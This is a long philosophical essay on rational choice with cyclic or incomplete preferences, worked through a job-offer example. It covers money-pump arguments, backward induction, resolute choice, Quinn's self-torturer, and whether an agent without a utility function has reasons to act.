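In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow recalls an old story about a diner who asks for steak when the choice is steak or chicken, but switches to chicken on hearing that there is also fish. He violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that if an option is impermissible in a choice between two, adding a third cannot make it permissible. Every rule that lets the client take one of her offers also violates this principle, because each offer loses to another when only those two are available. Her adviser must either give up the principle or tell her that whatever she does is wrong.

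Gallow's own example is a cycle in the choices of someone who wants nothing but money. She may take one of three boxes, whose contents depend on an earlier prediction of her choice that is 80% reliable:

| Prediction | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes A | Nothing | $100 | Bill for $100 |
| She takes B | Bill for $100 | Nothing | $100 |
| She takes C | $100 | Bill for $100 | Nothing |

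Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause and ignores what the act is evidence for. If only A and B are on offer, B comes out $70 better than A, however likely the client thinks she is to take it. Similarly, C comes out better than B, and A better than C. Gallow thinks that causal decision theorists can still respect the principle if they are more careful about when one decision counts as part of a larger one. This defence does not seem to help the client, since job A is the same job whether or not B is available.

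### A series of trades

The client's difficulties increase if she can exchange one job for another. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955, and it too was about job offers. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean offers a recruit a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is small, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because that difference is large. He starts with the full professorship and pays the dean $20 each time he exchanges his contract for one he prefers. After three exchanges, he has the full professorship again and is $60 poorer.

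The client could lose in the same way. Suppose she has accepted A, and a recruiter offers her C in exchange. She prefers C, so she agrees. He then offers her B for C, and finally A− for B, and she agrees each time. She ends up in firm A's job at lower pay, when she could have kept A by refusing to trade.

The covering rule does not prevent her from ending up with A−. When she considers everything she could end up with, the rule permits B, so she may plan to make the first two trades and stop. But when she holds B and the third offer arrives, only B and A− are left. A, the job that covered A−, is no longer available, and the rule now requires her to take A−.

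### Reasoning backwards

In both cases the client ignored what she would do later. If the recruiter could exploit her only because he knew about the later offers and she did not, her loss would be no sign that anything was wrong with her preferences. So suppose she knows the whole series in advance. She can work out what she would do at the last trade, take that as given when she considers the second, and then do the same for the first:

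| Trade | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: B for A− | A− | B | Accept |
| Second: C for B | A− | C | Refuse |
| First: A for C | C | A | Accept |

She trades A for C, refuses B, and has paid nothing. This is *backward induction*, and it defeats the standard money pump.

It also gives her a definite recommendation, which the covering rule could not do. But it recommends C only because of the job she started with. If she had started with B, and the recruiter had offered her A, then C, then B at lower pay, the same reasoning would have led her to stop at A. If she had started with C and the offers had followed the same cycle, she would have stopped at B. In each case, she ends up with the job she would have taken in a straight swap for the one she already held.

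### Pumps that work against foresight

Foresight is not enough if the recruiter can choose the series of offers. In one series that Gustafsson describes, the recruiter repeats any offer she refuses, up to three offers in all. The first offer is again C for A.

Suppose she accepts the first offer. The recruiter next offers B for C. If she accepts, the last offer will be A− for B, and she will take it. If she refuses, he will offer B again, and she will take it because no further offers will follow. Her second decision is therefore between A− and B, and she prefers A−.

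Suppose instead that she refuses the first offer. The recruiter offers C for A again. If she accepts, the last offer will be B for C, which she will take. If she refuses, the last offer will be C for A once more, and she will take that. This time she is deciding between B and C, and she prefers B.

So her first decision is whether to end up with A− or B. She accepts the trade and again pays for a job she could have kept for free.

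This argument requires her to assume, when predicting where each path leads, that she would choose sensibly even in parts of the series that she could reach only by making a mistake. But someone who had just made a mistake might no longer trust herself to choose sensibly. If she predicts further mistakes there, accepting the first offer could lead to C instead of A−, so she should refuse it.

The *upfront money pump* avoids the problem. She holds A throughout unless she accepts an offer, and accepting any offer ends the series:

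| Offer | Result if she accepts | Result if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: A− for A | A− | B | Accept |
| Second: B for A | B | C | Accept |
| Third: C for A | C | A | Accept |

She would take C at the third offer, so her second decision is between B and C, where she would take B. Her first decision is therefore between A− and B, so she takes the pay cut at once. If she had refused all three offers, she would have kept A at full pay.

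Here she needs to trust herself only as long as she has made no mistake. Suppose she could reach the third offer without making one. She would still trust herself and would take C, so refusing B at the second offer would have been a mistake, which contradicts the supposition. So if she reaches the second offer without a mistake, she will take B. But she prefers A− to B, so refusing A− at the first offer would be a mistake.

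The same design works for cycles of any length. If small, equal changes in pay don't change the order of her preferences, a longer series could make her give up more than $1,000,000. In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty had also tried to answer the foresight reply, by modifying the standard case and applying dominance reasoning to it.

One could object that taking A− was sensible, since the client knew she would not have stuck with A. Gustafsson accepts this but thinks the fault lies in her preferences, which are why she could not rely on herself to keep A. Whether she therefore has reason to change them is a separate question. An adviser who has to work with her existing preferences is in an awkward position, because reasoning carefully from them leads him to recommend a pay cut.

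The adviser could try a more cautious rule, called *self-regulation* in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Under this rule, the client avoids, whenever she can, any step after which permitted choices might lead to a job she would not have picked from the full list of possible results. The covering rule forbids picking A− from that list, so she refuses the first offer in the upfront pump. Gustafsson replies that the argument for accepting the offer still stands. He also describes a pump in which following self-regulation makes no difference.

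In that pump, the client starts with a ticket that gives her an equal chance of A, B or C. The recruiter offers to replace it with a ticket for the same jobs at slightly lower pay. If she refuses, he waits until she has drawn a job and then offers her the one she prefers to it (C if she drew A, A if she drew B, and B if she drew C), but with twice the cut in pay. She would accept any of these offers, so refusing the replacement would also leave her with an equal chance of the three jobs, at even lower pay. She cannot avoid a result that she would have rejected at the start, so she accepts the smaller cut.

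This assumes that she judges a ticket by the overall chances it gives her. She could instead compare the two results draw by draw. Whatever job she draws, she prefers what she would get later by refusing the cheaper ticket to what that ticket would give her, so she would refuse it, but then she would take the larger pay cut.

People who violate independence can also lose money, even if they can rank every gamble. Suppose someone with the common preferences in Allais's problem holds L3, which pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 out of 100. She prefers it to L4, which pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. Suppose she would also rather have a certain $2,400 than 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. A bookmaker first offers to replace L3 with the same gamble with a slightly smaller prize. If she refuses, he will tell her whether the winning ticket is among the first 34, and if it is, he will offer her $2,400 for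 her gamble. She knows she would accept that second offer, so refusing the first would turn L3 into L4. If the reduction in the prize is small enough, she would rather accept the first offer, even though she could keep L3 for free by refusing both.

### Making a plan and keeping to it

Every pump so far relies on what Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, the principle that what someone should choose at any point depends only on what she can still get. A client who can make plans and keep to them may reject this principle. In the upfront pump, she could decide at the outset to refuse all three offers, stick to that plan, and keep A at full pay. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*.

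The third offer would test her resolve, because she could then have C, which she would prefer to A. *Money-Pump Arguments* objects that it would be irrational to go against this preference, because the descriptions of the jobs already include everything she cares about. A defender can say that the plan serves her ends, since without it she would have ended up with A−. Gustafsson replies that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but it doesn't apply at the third offer, because she is no longer in danger of getting A− and the only alternative to A is a job she likes better.

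This reply is unlikely to persuade someone who believes in resolute choice, because it assumes that only the remaining options matter, and she thinks that having made a plan matters too. The objection is still serious for her adviser, who would have to tell her at the third offer to turn down the job she prefers in order to stick to a decision whose purpose she has already achieved.

Alternatively, adopting the plan might change her preferences so that she no longer preferred anything to A. She could then refuse each offer without a struggle. Gustafsson regards this as a success for the money-pump argument, because if she has to replace her preferences to be safe from exploitation, the old ones still seem irrational. He adds that if she can change her preferences at will, she has an option that the original description of the problem left out.

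An adviser does not need to know who won that argument if the plan works. Sticking to a plan will save the client from the pay cut, but she still has to choose which of the three jobs to plan for. She could plan to refuse every offer and keep A, to refuse the first two and take C, which she prefers to A, or to refuse the first and take B, which she prefers to C.

The client may also be unable to commit herself. In Gallow's view, agents who cannot commit themselves may make a series of choices that are each rational but together predictably ruin them, much as individually rational fishermen can empty a lake. He calls this an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons. The remedy is an outside commitment, such as a contract with firm A that the client cannot leave for a year.

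### Sequences of choices with incomplete preferences

The man who cannot compare the army with the priesthood can also end up worse off than he needed to be. Suppose he has an army post that pays $50,000. If someone offers him a place as a priest in exchange, he may accept because he has no preference between the two. He may then accept an army post at $49,000 for the same reason. But he may also refuse either trade, so a recruiter could not count on profiting from him.

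Gustafsson thinks the agent should refuse the first trade. If he made both trades, the second would not be the mistake, because by then the $50,000 post would be gone and he would have no preference between the remaining options, so the mistake must be the first. Whether the first trade is rational cannot depend on what he does later, so it would be a mistake even if he went on to refuse the second. More generally, he should refuse to move on if doing so might leave him with something worse than he could have now and could not leave him with anything better.

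This cautious rule protects him in the simple case, but Gustafsson has designed a series of offers that uses it against him. The man again starts with the $50,000 army post and keeps it unless he accepts an offer, which ends the series. He has no preference between any of these army posts and the priesthood, with or without a reduced stipend:

| Offer | Possible results if he refuses | What caution recommends |
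|---|---|---|
| First: army post at $49,000 | Army at $48,000, or priesthood | Accept |
| Second: army post at $48,000 | Priesthood | Either |
| Third: priesthood | Army at $50,000, or priesthood on a reduced stipend | Accept |
| Fourth: priesthood on a reduced stipend | Army at $50,000 | Either |

At the fourth offer he might accept or refuse. At the third he would accept, because refusing might leave him with a reduced stipend instead of the full one and could not bring him anything he prefers to the priesthood. At the second he might accept or refuse. At the first he would accept, because refusing might leave him with the army post at $48,000 instead of $49,000 and could not bring him anything better. He therefore ends up with $49,000, when he could have kept $50,000 by refusing every offer.

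The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in asking whether arguments of this kind show that advanced AI systems would maximise expected utility, has proposed a different rule, under which an agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. In the simple case, the man may give up the army post at $50,000 to become a priest, but he will not then take the army post at $49,000.

The rule also protects him in the longer series. If he reached the fourth offer, he would already have turned down a full stipend, so he would refuse a reduced one and keep his post. At the third offer, he could therefore become a priest on a full stipend or refuse and keep his post. At the second, he would refuse $48,000 because he had already turned down $49,000. So he knows at the first offer that refusing will leave him either in the army on $50,000 or in the priesthood on a full stipend. The army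 post at $50,000 is better than what he is being offered and the priesthood is no worse, so he refuses.

Following this rule never requires him to act against his preferences, provided that his strict preferences are transitive, he knows what offers are coming and he can foresee his own choices. Suppose the rule forbids y because he has turned down x, which he prefers to y. If he preferred y to z, then by transitivity he would also prefer x to z, so the rule would forbid z too. He therefore never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one. He will also always have a permitted option, since he would not have turned down x unless he could expect to get something no worse.

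Gustafsson can object that the rule violates separability. When the man refuses the reduced stipend, he is influenced by a better one he can no longer have, and Gustafsson would treat that as a sunk cost. But this objection is weaker here than against the resolute client, because she has to refuse a job she prefers, while the man has no preference between his remaining options. He needs some way of choosing, and it is hard to see what is irrational about choosing in a way that prevents a loss.

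The client could also follow Thornley's rule. In the upfront pump, she would refuse A− and B. The rule would then forbid her to take C, because she had turned down B, which she prefers to C. So she would keep A at full pay, but she would have to act against her preference for C over A. The proof that the rule never requires this assumes transitive preferences, and hers are not transitive.

### Why avoiding cycles is not enough for transitivity

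Thornley also points out that a money pump argument against cyclic preferences does not establish full transitivity. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z, but cannot compare x with z, has preferences that are neither cyclic nor transitive.

To exploit him, a trader might let him choose between x and z, then offer to replace z with y for a small fee and y with x for another. If he took z, he would end up paying two fees for x. But he can foresee this, so he takes x at the start and pays nothing.

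The agent's behaviour is still odd. Without the later offers he might have chosen z, so the chance to improve on z puts him off choosing it. He would pay one fee to have x immediately, since he expects to pay two if he takes z. Thornley is inclined to call this irrational, but notes that the agent never settles for something worse than another option open to him.

Indifference can also protect a person from the money pump. If the client were indifferent between A and C, she would not have to take C at the third offer, so the reasoning that led her to accept A− would fail. *Money-Pump Arguments* therefore argues separately against complete preferences that contain no strict cycle but still violate transitivity.

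The argument assumes that preferences have to be complete. Gustafsson defends this assumption with the series of offers about the army and the priesthood, and his arguments for continuity and for the full version of independence also depend on it. If Thornley's rule is a good answer to that series, all of these arguments lose a premise. The money pump against the Allais chooser does not need completeness, because it supports a weaker version of independence that Gustafsson can defend without it.

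### The self-torturer

Some people have to decide repeatedly whether to go one step further. In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device that can give him a continuous electric current. Its dial starts at 0 and goes up to 1,000. Once a week he may turn it up by one setting in exchange for $10,000, but he can never turn it back. He cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings, but at the highest ones he would be in such pain that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0.

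If his adviser considers each week on its own, the adviser will tell the man to go on every time, because the man prefers each setting, with the extra $10,000, to the one before. The man will end up at setting 1,000 with $10 million and a life of agony, and will wish he had never started.

He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. These preferences form a cycle, so no setting is maximal, and the top cycle contains all of them, including the one that ruins him. The covering rule does somewhat better because it excludes 1,000, but it does not determine where he should stop. He prefers 0 to 1,000, and presumably also to the neighbouring settings that 1,000 beats, so 0 covers 1,000.

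If he looked ahead, he would stop somewhere, but for a poor reason. As a crude illustration, suppose he prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 150 steps apart, and otherwise prefers the lower. From any setting above 850 he would go on to 1,000. At 850 he would stop, because 1,000 is too far away to be worth going to. From anywhere between 700 and 850 he would go on to 850, and at 700 he would stop. The same reasoning gives earlier stopping points at 550, 400, 250 and 100. A man who starts at 0 and foresees all this will go on to 100 and stop there, with $1 million.

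If 50 settings are added at the top of the dial, the stopping points become 900, 750, 600, 450, 300, 150 and 0, so he should never start. The added settings, which he had no intention of using, have cost him $1 million. As with the client and the recruiter, the advice depends on how the series happens to end.

Quinn's solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point before he begins, and to stop when he reaches it. Suppose he decides on setting 100, where he would have a mild ache and $1 million. If he keeps to this, he will avoid the disaster and be much richer than if he had refused the device. He could not have reached this outcome by following his preferences from week to week or the rule of taking a maximal option.

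The dispute is about what he should do when he reaches his planned stopping point. One more step would make no difference he could feel and would bring him another $10,000. By Gustafsson's standard, he should take it, because his plan is in the past and he prefers to go on. A defender of Quinn can answer that whatever justifies this step will also justify the next, and that the agent already knows where continuing leads. But he could still take one more step and then stop, which he would prefer to stopping now.

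Some philosophers instead reject the puzzle's description, because if no step made the man's condition worse, a thousand steps could not either. Gustafsson notes that a coffee drinker can tell apart two cups that taste the same to her if only one of them tastes different from a third, which is also how the transitive core ranked neighbouring cups. Similarly, there may be a setting that the man can tell apart from 0 but not from 1, which would be a sign that the first step changed something. He could reply that a change he can detect only indirectly is still not worth giving up $10,000 to avoid. He is then treating a small harm as no harm, and his adviser can show him what those harms add up to.

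The adviser would also have to help him choose the stopping point. One method is to compare only settings that are far enough apart to feel different, such as every hundredth one. The man might be able to rank those from best to worst and choose the best. But a list that started from 50 could lead him to a different setting, and he would have no more reason to use one list than the other. If he does not trust himself to stop, he can have an engineer make the dial lock at the setting he chooses. That removes the temptation to go on, but for any setting he gives the engineer, there is another that he would prefer.

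## Whether an agent without a utility function has reasons to act

The adviser has assumed that the client has reasons to take one of the three job offers, and that the only difficulty is working out which one. A philosopher who thinks that reasons depend on preferences may doubt that the client has such reasons. If only the client's preferences could make one job a better choice than another, and they rank no job highest, she can seem to have no reason to do anything at all.

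### The argument

1. An agent's reasons to act come from what her preferences, taken together, favour.
2. What her preferences favour is the act with the highest utility.
3. If her preferences are incoherent, no utility function fits them, so no act has the highest utility.
4. So her preferences favour nothing, and she has no reason to do anything.

This argument is a reconstruction from claims that appear separately in the literature. Premise 1 is a strict form of the neo-Humean view. In a review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality*, Buchak (2009) attributes a similar view to him. On his account, when someone is deciding what to do, her current preferences and beliefs determine her only reasons to act. Premise 2 follows the definition of rational choice that Wedgwood attributes to neo-Humeans and then attacks: a rational agent takes an option only if no available alternative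 has a higher expected utility, where utility measures preference. Premise 3 is the formalist view of utility.

Most theorists would not go as far as this conclusion. In *Practical Reason and Preference*, Morris and Ripstein summarise the traditional theory of rational choice as holding that an agent with intransitive preferences *may* be unable to achieve her ends, because for every option there may be another that she prefers. That claim applies only to some situations, and whether the client is in one depends on which jobs she can have.

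### Three menus

Suppose only A and D are open to her. She prefers A, and the numbers 1 and 0 represent that preference, so there is a utility function for this choice. The argument's conclusion follows here only if "taken together" covers her preferences about jobs she cannot have. But those preferences do not support D either. She ranks D below every offer, and no chain of her preferences leads from D back to A. It would be strange if conflicting preferences about which offer is best removed her reason to leave a job she likes less than any of them.

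Now suppose that she can have only A or B. She prefers A, but this time her other preferences are relevant, because she also prefers B to C and C to A. If her reasons come from all her preferences together, the chain through C arguably cancels her direct preference for A, but if only preferences among available options count, she has reason to take A. The transitive core also differs between the two menus, since it includes her preference for A over D but not for A over B.

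A, B and C must all be available before she prefers some other option to each one she could take. Even then, we can draw three different conclusions: that no act is best, that no act is favoured over another, or that nothing counts for any act.

| Menu | Is one act best? | Is one act favoured over another? | Does anything count for an act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | Yes, A | A over D | A's pay, interest and location |
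| A or B | Yes, A, unless the chain through C matters | A over B, with the same proviso | A's pay and location, B's interest |
| A, B or C | No | Each offer over one of the others | The attractions of each offer |

The premises support the conclusion that no act on the last menu is best. To conclude that no act is favoured over another, we must also assume that an agent's preferences favour one act over another only if the first has more utility. A formalist is in a poor position to assume this because he infers utility from preferences. The client must already prefer A to D before any number can represent that preference.

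"Nothing counts for any act" is a still stronger claim. A patient offered two equally good treatments has no reason to take one over the other, but she may have excellent reasons to take each. A formalist utility function could not represent those reasons, because its zero point is arbitrary. We could subtract 2 from each of Ruth's utilities and make them all negative. If utility were the only source of reasons, even Ruth, who has a utility function, would have reasons only to take one job rather than another, and never simply to take a job, so the lack of such reasons would have nothing to do with incoherence.

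### Reasons from single preferences and desires

The simplest reply to the argument is to drop "taken together" from premise 1. If preferences can supply reasons at all, the client's preference for A over D seems able to supply one by itself. Morris and Ripstein attribute to David Gauthier the view that a person is rationally required to satisfy the preferences she both expresses and is disposed to act on. Where her attitudes and behaviour diverge, there is no consistent advice about what it is rational for her to do. The client says that she prefers A to D, and she would choose A over D, so this preference qualifies regardless of what is wrong with her other preferences.

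A defender of premise 1 can answer that a single preference doesn't settle what someone should do, because her other preferences may oppose it. But a preference can give her a reason to act without settling the matter. When the client chooses among the three offers, her preferences give her a reason to take A rather than B, another to take B rather than C, and another to take C rather than A. She therefore has reasons to act, although they conflict.

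Her desires for particular features, such as more money or a better location, may also supply reasons, and these desires don't require an overall ranking of jobs. Humeans disagree about how much weight to put on such desires. The 1988 dissertation *'Humean' Rationality, Morality, and Reasons for Action* defends a preference-based view of practical reason but denies that it implies that all reasons come from individual desires, a theory the dissertation treats as easily refuted. On this view, someone can accept that preferences determine what it is rational to do and still reject premise 1.

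### Coherence relative to a goal

Another reply is that acting for reasons requires some coherence, but perhaps not coherence in everything. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* starts from an experiment about job offers. Students chose between a job paying $31,500 with 15 days' holiday and one paying $36,500 with five. The researchers later showed them the first job again and asked what salary would make a job with five days' holiday equally attractive. Most students had chosen the higher-paying job, but they now named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the job with the longer holiday.

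Many psychologists conclude from such reversals that people often construct their preferences when they face a particular decision. Kim argues that if they do, we cannot assume that a requirement of coherence within one decision also applies to a person's standing beliefs and desires. For example, someone might prefer seafood to steak when planning a holiday and steak to seafood when ordering lunch.

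She might face a decision about anything, including a lottery whose prize is a donkey in a blue hat. For her preferences to cohere across all such decisions, she would have to evaluate complete descriptions of the world, down to whether corn grows on the eastern shore of Lake Winnebago. Nobody can grasp such descriptions. Kim compares demanding this coherence to asking people for a transitive ranking, from most to least startling, of sounds only dogs can hear. He proposes instead that the requirements of instrumental rationality are local and relative to a goal, and that people can be rational to varying degrees.

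The client has a coherent ranking of the jobs for the goal of earning more (A, B, C, D) and another for the goal of living somewhere pleasant, and she would rather leave D for any of the three offers. She can pursue any of these goals sensibly without a utility function for everything she cares about. Her preferences among the three offers are harder to defend in this way, because she can easily think about three jobs at once and the conflict arises within a single decision. On a graded view, we can add at most that she is close to coherence, since changing one of her six preferences would make them coherent.

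In *Instrumental Rationality Revamped*, Andreou (2023) argues that instrumental rationality must take into account categorial appraisals as well as relational ones. Relational appraisals include preferring one option to another, while categorial appraisals place an option in a category such as "good" or "terrible". As Thoma summarises the resulting requirement, someone making a series of choices should not end up in a worse category than one she could have reached, barring unexpected developments. The self-torturer's preferences run in a circle, but if he considers a life at setting 1,000 terrible and a life at setting 100 good, this requirement gives him a reason not to reach 1,000.

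Similarly, the client has a reason to leave D if she considers it a poor job and the offers good ones. But she may also consider both A and A− good, and then the requirement would not stop her from accepting the pay cut. Thoma notes that the requirement is revisionary in any case, because many decision theorists think rationality constrains people only at a single time, not over a series of choices.

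### Desires that preferences misreport

A realist about utility rejects premise 3. If the client's utilities are the strengths of her desires, they might rank the offers even though her preferences do not. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* develops a similar Humean view in answer to the charge that Humeans cannot explain irrational action. It distinguishes a desire's standing strength from how strongly it moves someone at a given moment. When the client sees or thinks vividly of something she wants, that desire can move her more strongly than its standing strength warrants, and she may then act against the balance of her desires.

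A passing distortion is unlikely to explain the client's cycle, because she has given the same answers on different days and explains all three by the same rule. It could have explained the cycle if, for example, she had compared C with A only when a photograph of C's coastline was on her desk.

Sobel (1997), in *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, draws a different distinction, between "pairwise preferences" and preferences in the ordinary sense. Pairwise preferences are certain hypothetical choices, and he argues that they can form a cycle even in a rational agent. Ordinary preferences, he says, are relations between a person's actual valuations and cannot form a cycle. If the client's three answers show only what she would choose from each pair, they don't show how she values the jobs. That weakens premise 3, but it doesn't supply the missing utilities, because valuations that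 never form a cycle may still not rank the jobs she needs to compare.

### Reasons that come before preferences

All these replies derive reasons from preferences or desires. Two essays that Morris and Ripstein introduce reverse the order. Robert Brandom argues that the concept of preference presupposes the idea of a reason and so cannot explain it. Ripstein argues that people can use their tastes to justify a choice only if there is already an independent account of what they have reason to do.

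Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, build a formal model in which an agent's preferences depend on her reasons. A *motivating reason* is a proposition that can affect how she ranks the options it is true of, such as "this job pays well". Their two main assumptions are that she is indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both, and that her preference between two options does not change if a further reason starts to motivate her but is true of neither.

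They prove that an agent satisfies both assumptions if and only if a single *weighing relation* accounts for her preferences, whichever reasons motivate her. This relation ranks combinations of reasons. She prefers x to y exactly when it ranks the motivating reasons true of x above those true of y.

In one of their examples, a buyer chooses among three cars. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and environmentally friendly, and the Hybrid is big and environmentally friendly. Her ranking depends on what motivates her:

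| Motivating reasons | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and size | Hummer | Beetle | Hybrid |
| Size and environment | Hybrid | Hummer | Beetle |
| Speed and environment | Beetle | Hybrid | Hummer |

If all three reasons motivate her at once, she is indifferent among the cars. Each of these rankings is orderly, so she is coherent as long as her motives stay the same. But suppose she ignores whatever two cars have in common when she compares them, as people often do. The Beetle and the Hybrid differ in speed and size, so she prefers the Beetle. The Hybrid and the Hummer differ in speed and environmental friendliness, so she prefers the Hybrid. The Hummer and the Beetle differ in size and environmental friendliness, so she prefers the Hummer. These preferences form a cycle, a possibility Dietrich and List point out in a note.

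Every preference in this cycle rests on a reason. The Beetle's speed still counts in its favor after the buyer discovers that her preferences form a cycle, because that reason never depended on the cycle. The same is true of the client's reasons for taking A, which pays well whether or not she can rank it against C. Someone who accepts that reasons explain preferences, rather than the reverse, will therefore reject premise 1.

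The model does not prove that the order of explanation is right, and it does not quite fit the client. Dietrich and List assume that an agent's preferences are complete and transitive for any fixed set of motivating reasons. The client considers pay, interest and location throughout and still has cyclic preferences. Dietrich and List are also mainly concerned with what motivates people, which may differ from what ought to motivate them. A reckless driver has a *normative* reason to prefer driving safely, even if he does not care about the danger to others. Dietrich and List say one can reinterpret their model in terms of normative reasons, but the model does not determine what those reasons are.

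Even good reasons may not determine what an agent should choose. The car buyer's weighing relation is circular, because she ranks speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. Dietrich and List attribute this to the limited range of cars. If there were also a car with each of these attractions alone and a car with none, her ranking when all the reasons motivated her would have to put these combinations in order. An adviser could similarly ask the client to rank imaginary jobs with one attraction each, though her answers might not be transitive.

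### Wedgwood's argument for expected goodness

Wedgwood agrees with neo-Humeans that rational choices maximise the expectation of some kind of value, but denies that this value can be utility. On the neo-Humean view, preferences must guide choice, so that a rational agent never takes an option when she prefers another available one. They must also satisfy the coherence axioms, or no utility function can measure them. Wedgwood argues that no ordinary mental state meets both requirements without making utility superfluous.

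We could easily define preference so that it meets the axioms, but preferences in that sense might be a bad guide to choice. If "she prefers x to y" meant "she expects more money from x than from y", her preferences would be transitive because "more than" is transitive. But suppose a ticket pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Its expected payout is infinite, yet a rational person would not give everything she owns for it. Under this definition, we could also describe her choices in terms of expected money without mentioning utility.

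Wedgwood therefore looks for a real mental state that the word "preference" might pick out, and considers liking, choosing and judging better.

Likings are quick emotional responses to particular aspects of a thing. Someone can enjoy a friend's company because he is witty and dislike it because he is callous, or feel both drawn to and repelled by the prospect of reading a long, difficult book. These mixed feelings don't produce a single consistent ranking, but they aren't irrational, so likings don't have to satisfy the axioms. A neo-Humean might reply that preferences are desires formed after considering everything relevant. Wedgwood answers that a state formed this way is closer to a choice or a judgement.

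If a preference is a choice, then preferring x to y means choosing x on the condition that one chooses x or y. A person who picks at random between equally good options expresses no preference, so Wedgwood counts only the earlier step of deciding which options are eligible. But an option's eligibility can depend on what else is available. When the man who cannot compare the army with the priesthood is also offered a better-paid army post, the ordinary army post becomes ineligible, but the priesthood remains eligible. On this reading, he now prefers the priesthood to the ordinary army post, although he did not when they were his only options.

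No utility function can reflect this, because it assigns each option the same number on every menu. The neo-Humean could count "the priesthood, when two army posts are available" as a separate option. But the representation theorems require the same outcome to appear in many different gambles, which is impossible if every outcome belongs to only one menu. Realism about utility would not help either. Someone can *want* one thing more strongly than another, but it is hard to see what it would mean to *choose* A over B more strongly than C over D.

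That leaves the view that preferring an option means judging it better, which is roughly how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines preference. Wedgwood treats such a judgement as a belief about which option is better, and beliefs come in degrees. Suppose the client is 51% confident that A is better than B by one unit, and 49% confident that B is better than A by 100 units. She thinks A is probably better, but it would be rational to take B, whose expected advantage is 0.49 × 100 − 0.51 × 1, or about 48 units. If preferring A meant believing that it was probably better, a rational person would sometimes choose against her preference.

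She should be guided by how good she expects each option to be. If we define preferring an option as having a higher expectation of its goodness, her preferences will satisfy all the coherence axioms, provided that her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. But then her beliefs about goodness explain her choice, and utility is as superfluous as it was when preference meant expecting more money. Wedgwood concludes that a rational choice maximises expected goodness. He calls this a neo-Aristotelian view, and the relevant kind of goodness *choiceworthiness*.

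On this view, the client has reasons to act if some jobs are better choices than others, whatever shape her preferences have. Suppose she is unsure whether pay or location matters more to the goodness of a job, and her beliefs are as follows:

| | If pay matters more (0.6) | If location matters more (0.4) | Expected goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 5.4 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 6 |

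She should take A, although she prefers C to A when she counts attributes. If she has no such beliefs, Wedgwood's theory still allows that no option in a set may be better than the others, even if they are not exactly equal. All three offers might then be maximally choiceworthy, and D less so.

Wedgwood also thinks that choiceworthiness can vary with the menu, as the army example suggests. If so, the client's three answers might all be correct, though he does not discuss this consequence. A could be the better choice from A and B, B from B and C, and C from C and A, without contradiction, because these are three different menus. She would then have to evaluate the three offers afresh when all of them were available, because she could not infer from her answers about pairs which was best.

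Bermúdez objects to basing decision theory on goodness. Buchak reports his view that objective betterness cannot guide action, because people have access to what is good only through their beliefs. Wedgwood's theory seems to avoid this objection, since expected goodness is calculated from beliefs. Bermúdez thinks that a subjective notion of goodness would bring back the problems of basing utility on preference, but beliefs about goodness, unlike preferences, can be false. Buchak suspects that a standard can be normative even if an agent cannot use it in deliberation. If Buchak is right, the client might have most reason to take A even if neither she nor her adviser can discover this.

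### What a neo-Humean can say

Jean Hampton made a similar argument against preference-based accounts of reason. In *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason*, she contrasts two ways of understanding the theory. Gauthier takes it to implement the idea that reason's only role is to serve an agent's ends, while Savage's work suggests that it formally describes reasoning and is not an account of means and ends.

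Either reading raises a problem for the argument that the client has no reasons. If the theory is formal, failing to satisfy it shows that something is wrong with the form of her attitudes, and it is unclear why that would remove her reasons. If the theory is about serving her ends, she still has ends, including a better salary and more interesting work, and D serves them worse than the offers do.

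In *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton goes further and argues that we cannot understand even instrumental reasons without appealing to some objective authority. Even if A would serve the client's desire for money, we still have to explain why that fact counts in favour of taking A. Hampton thinks the neo-Humean cannot explain this while rejecting every standard that is independent of what people want.

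Dreier (1996) takes the other side in *Rational preference*, asking what "utility" would have to mean for decision theory to be a theory of practical rationality. An economist predicting what corporations will do can take it to mean profit, but that meaning doesn't work for a theory of how people ought to choose. Dreier hopes a suitable meaning exists, because he finds Humeanism very attractive and thinks that, if it is true, decision theory must play "a very large part" in its account of practical rationality.

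A neo-Humean can say that the axioms describe coherent preferences and keep a simpler principle for incoherent ones, such as that an agent has some reason to do what she prefers. This gives up premise 2 but keeps the idea that the agent's own attitudes are the only standard. The client still gets the advice to leave D. Choice rules for cycles, such as the covering rule, can extend the principle to menus with more options without using a utility function.

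The neo-Humean can also answer Wedgwood by denying that a preference has to be a liking, a choice or a belief. Daniel Hausman, for example, describes preference as a total comparative evaluation that combines with beliefs to determine what a person chooses. Wedgwood replies that Hausman never explains how this differs from judging one thing better than another. But the neo-Humean can say that a judgement that A is better than C is mistaken if A is not better, whereas a preference for A over C is mistaken only if it fails to fit the client's other attitudes.

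He can also reply that choiceworthiness is open to the same charge of redundancy. Wedgwood admits that choiceworthiness cannot be an ordinary kind of goodness, because it seems rational to take 100 units of any ordinary good for certain over an even chance of 0 or 201. It has to be "tailor-made" for a theory of rational choice. Until someone says what makes one job more choiceworthy than another, telling the client to maximise choiceworthiness is hardly more informative than telling her to maximise utility, though it does at least direct her attention to the jobs, about which she might learn something new.

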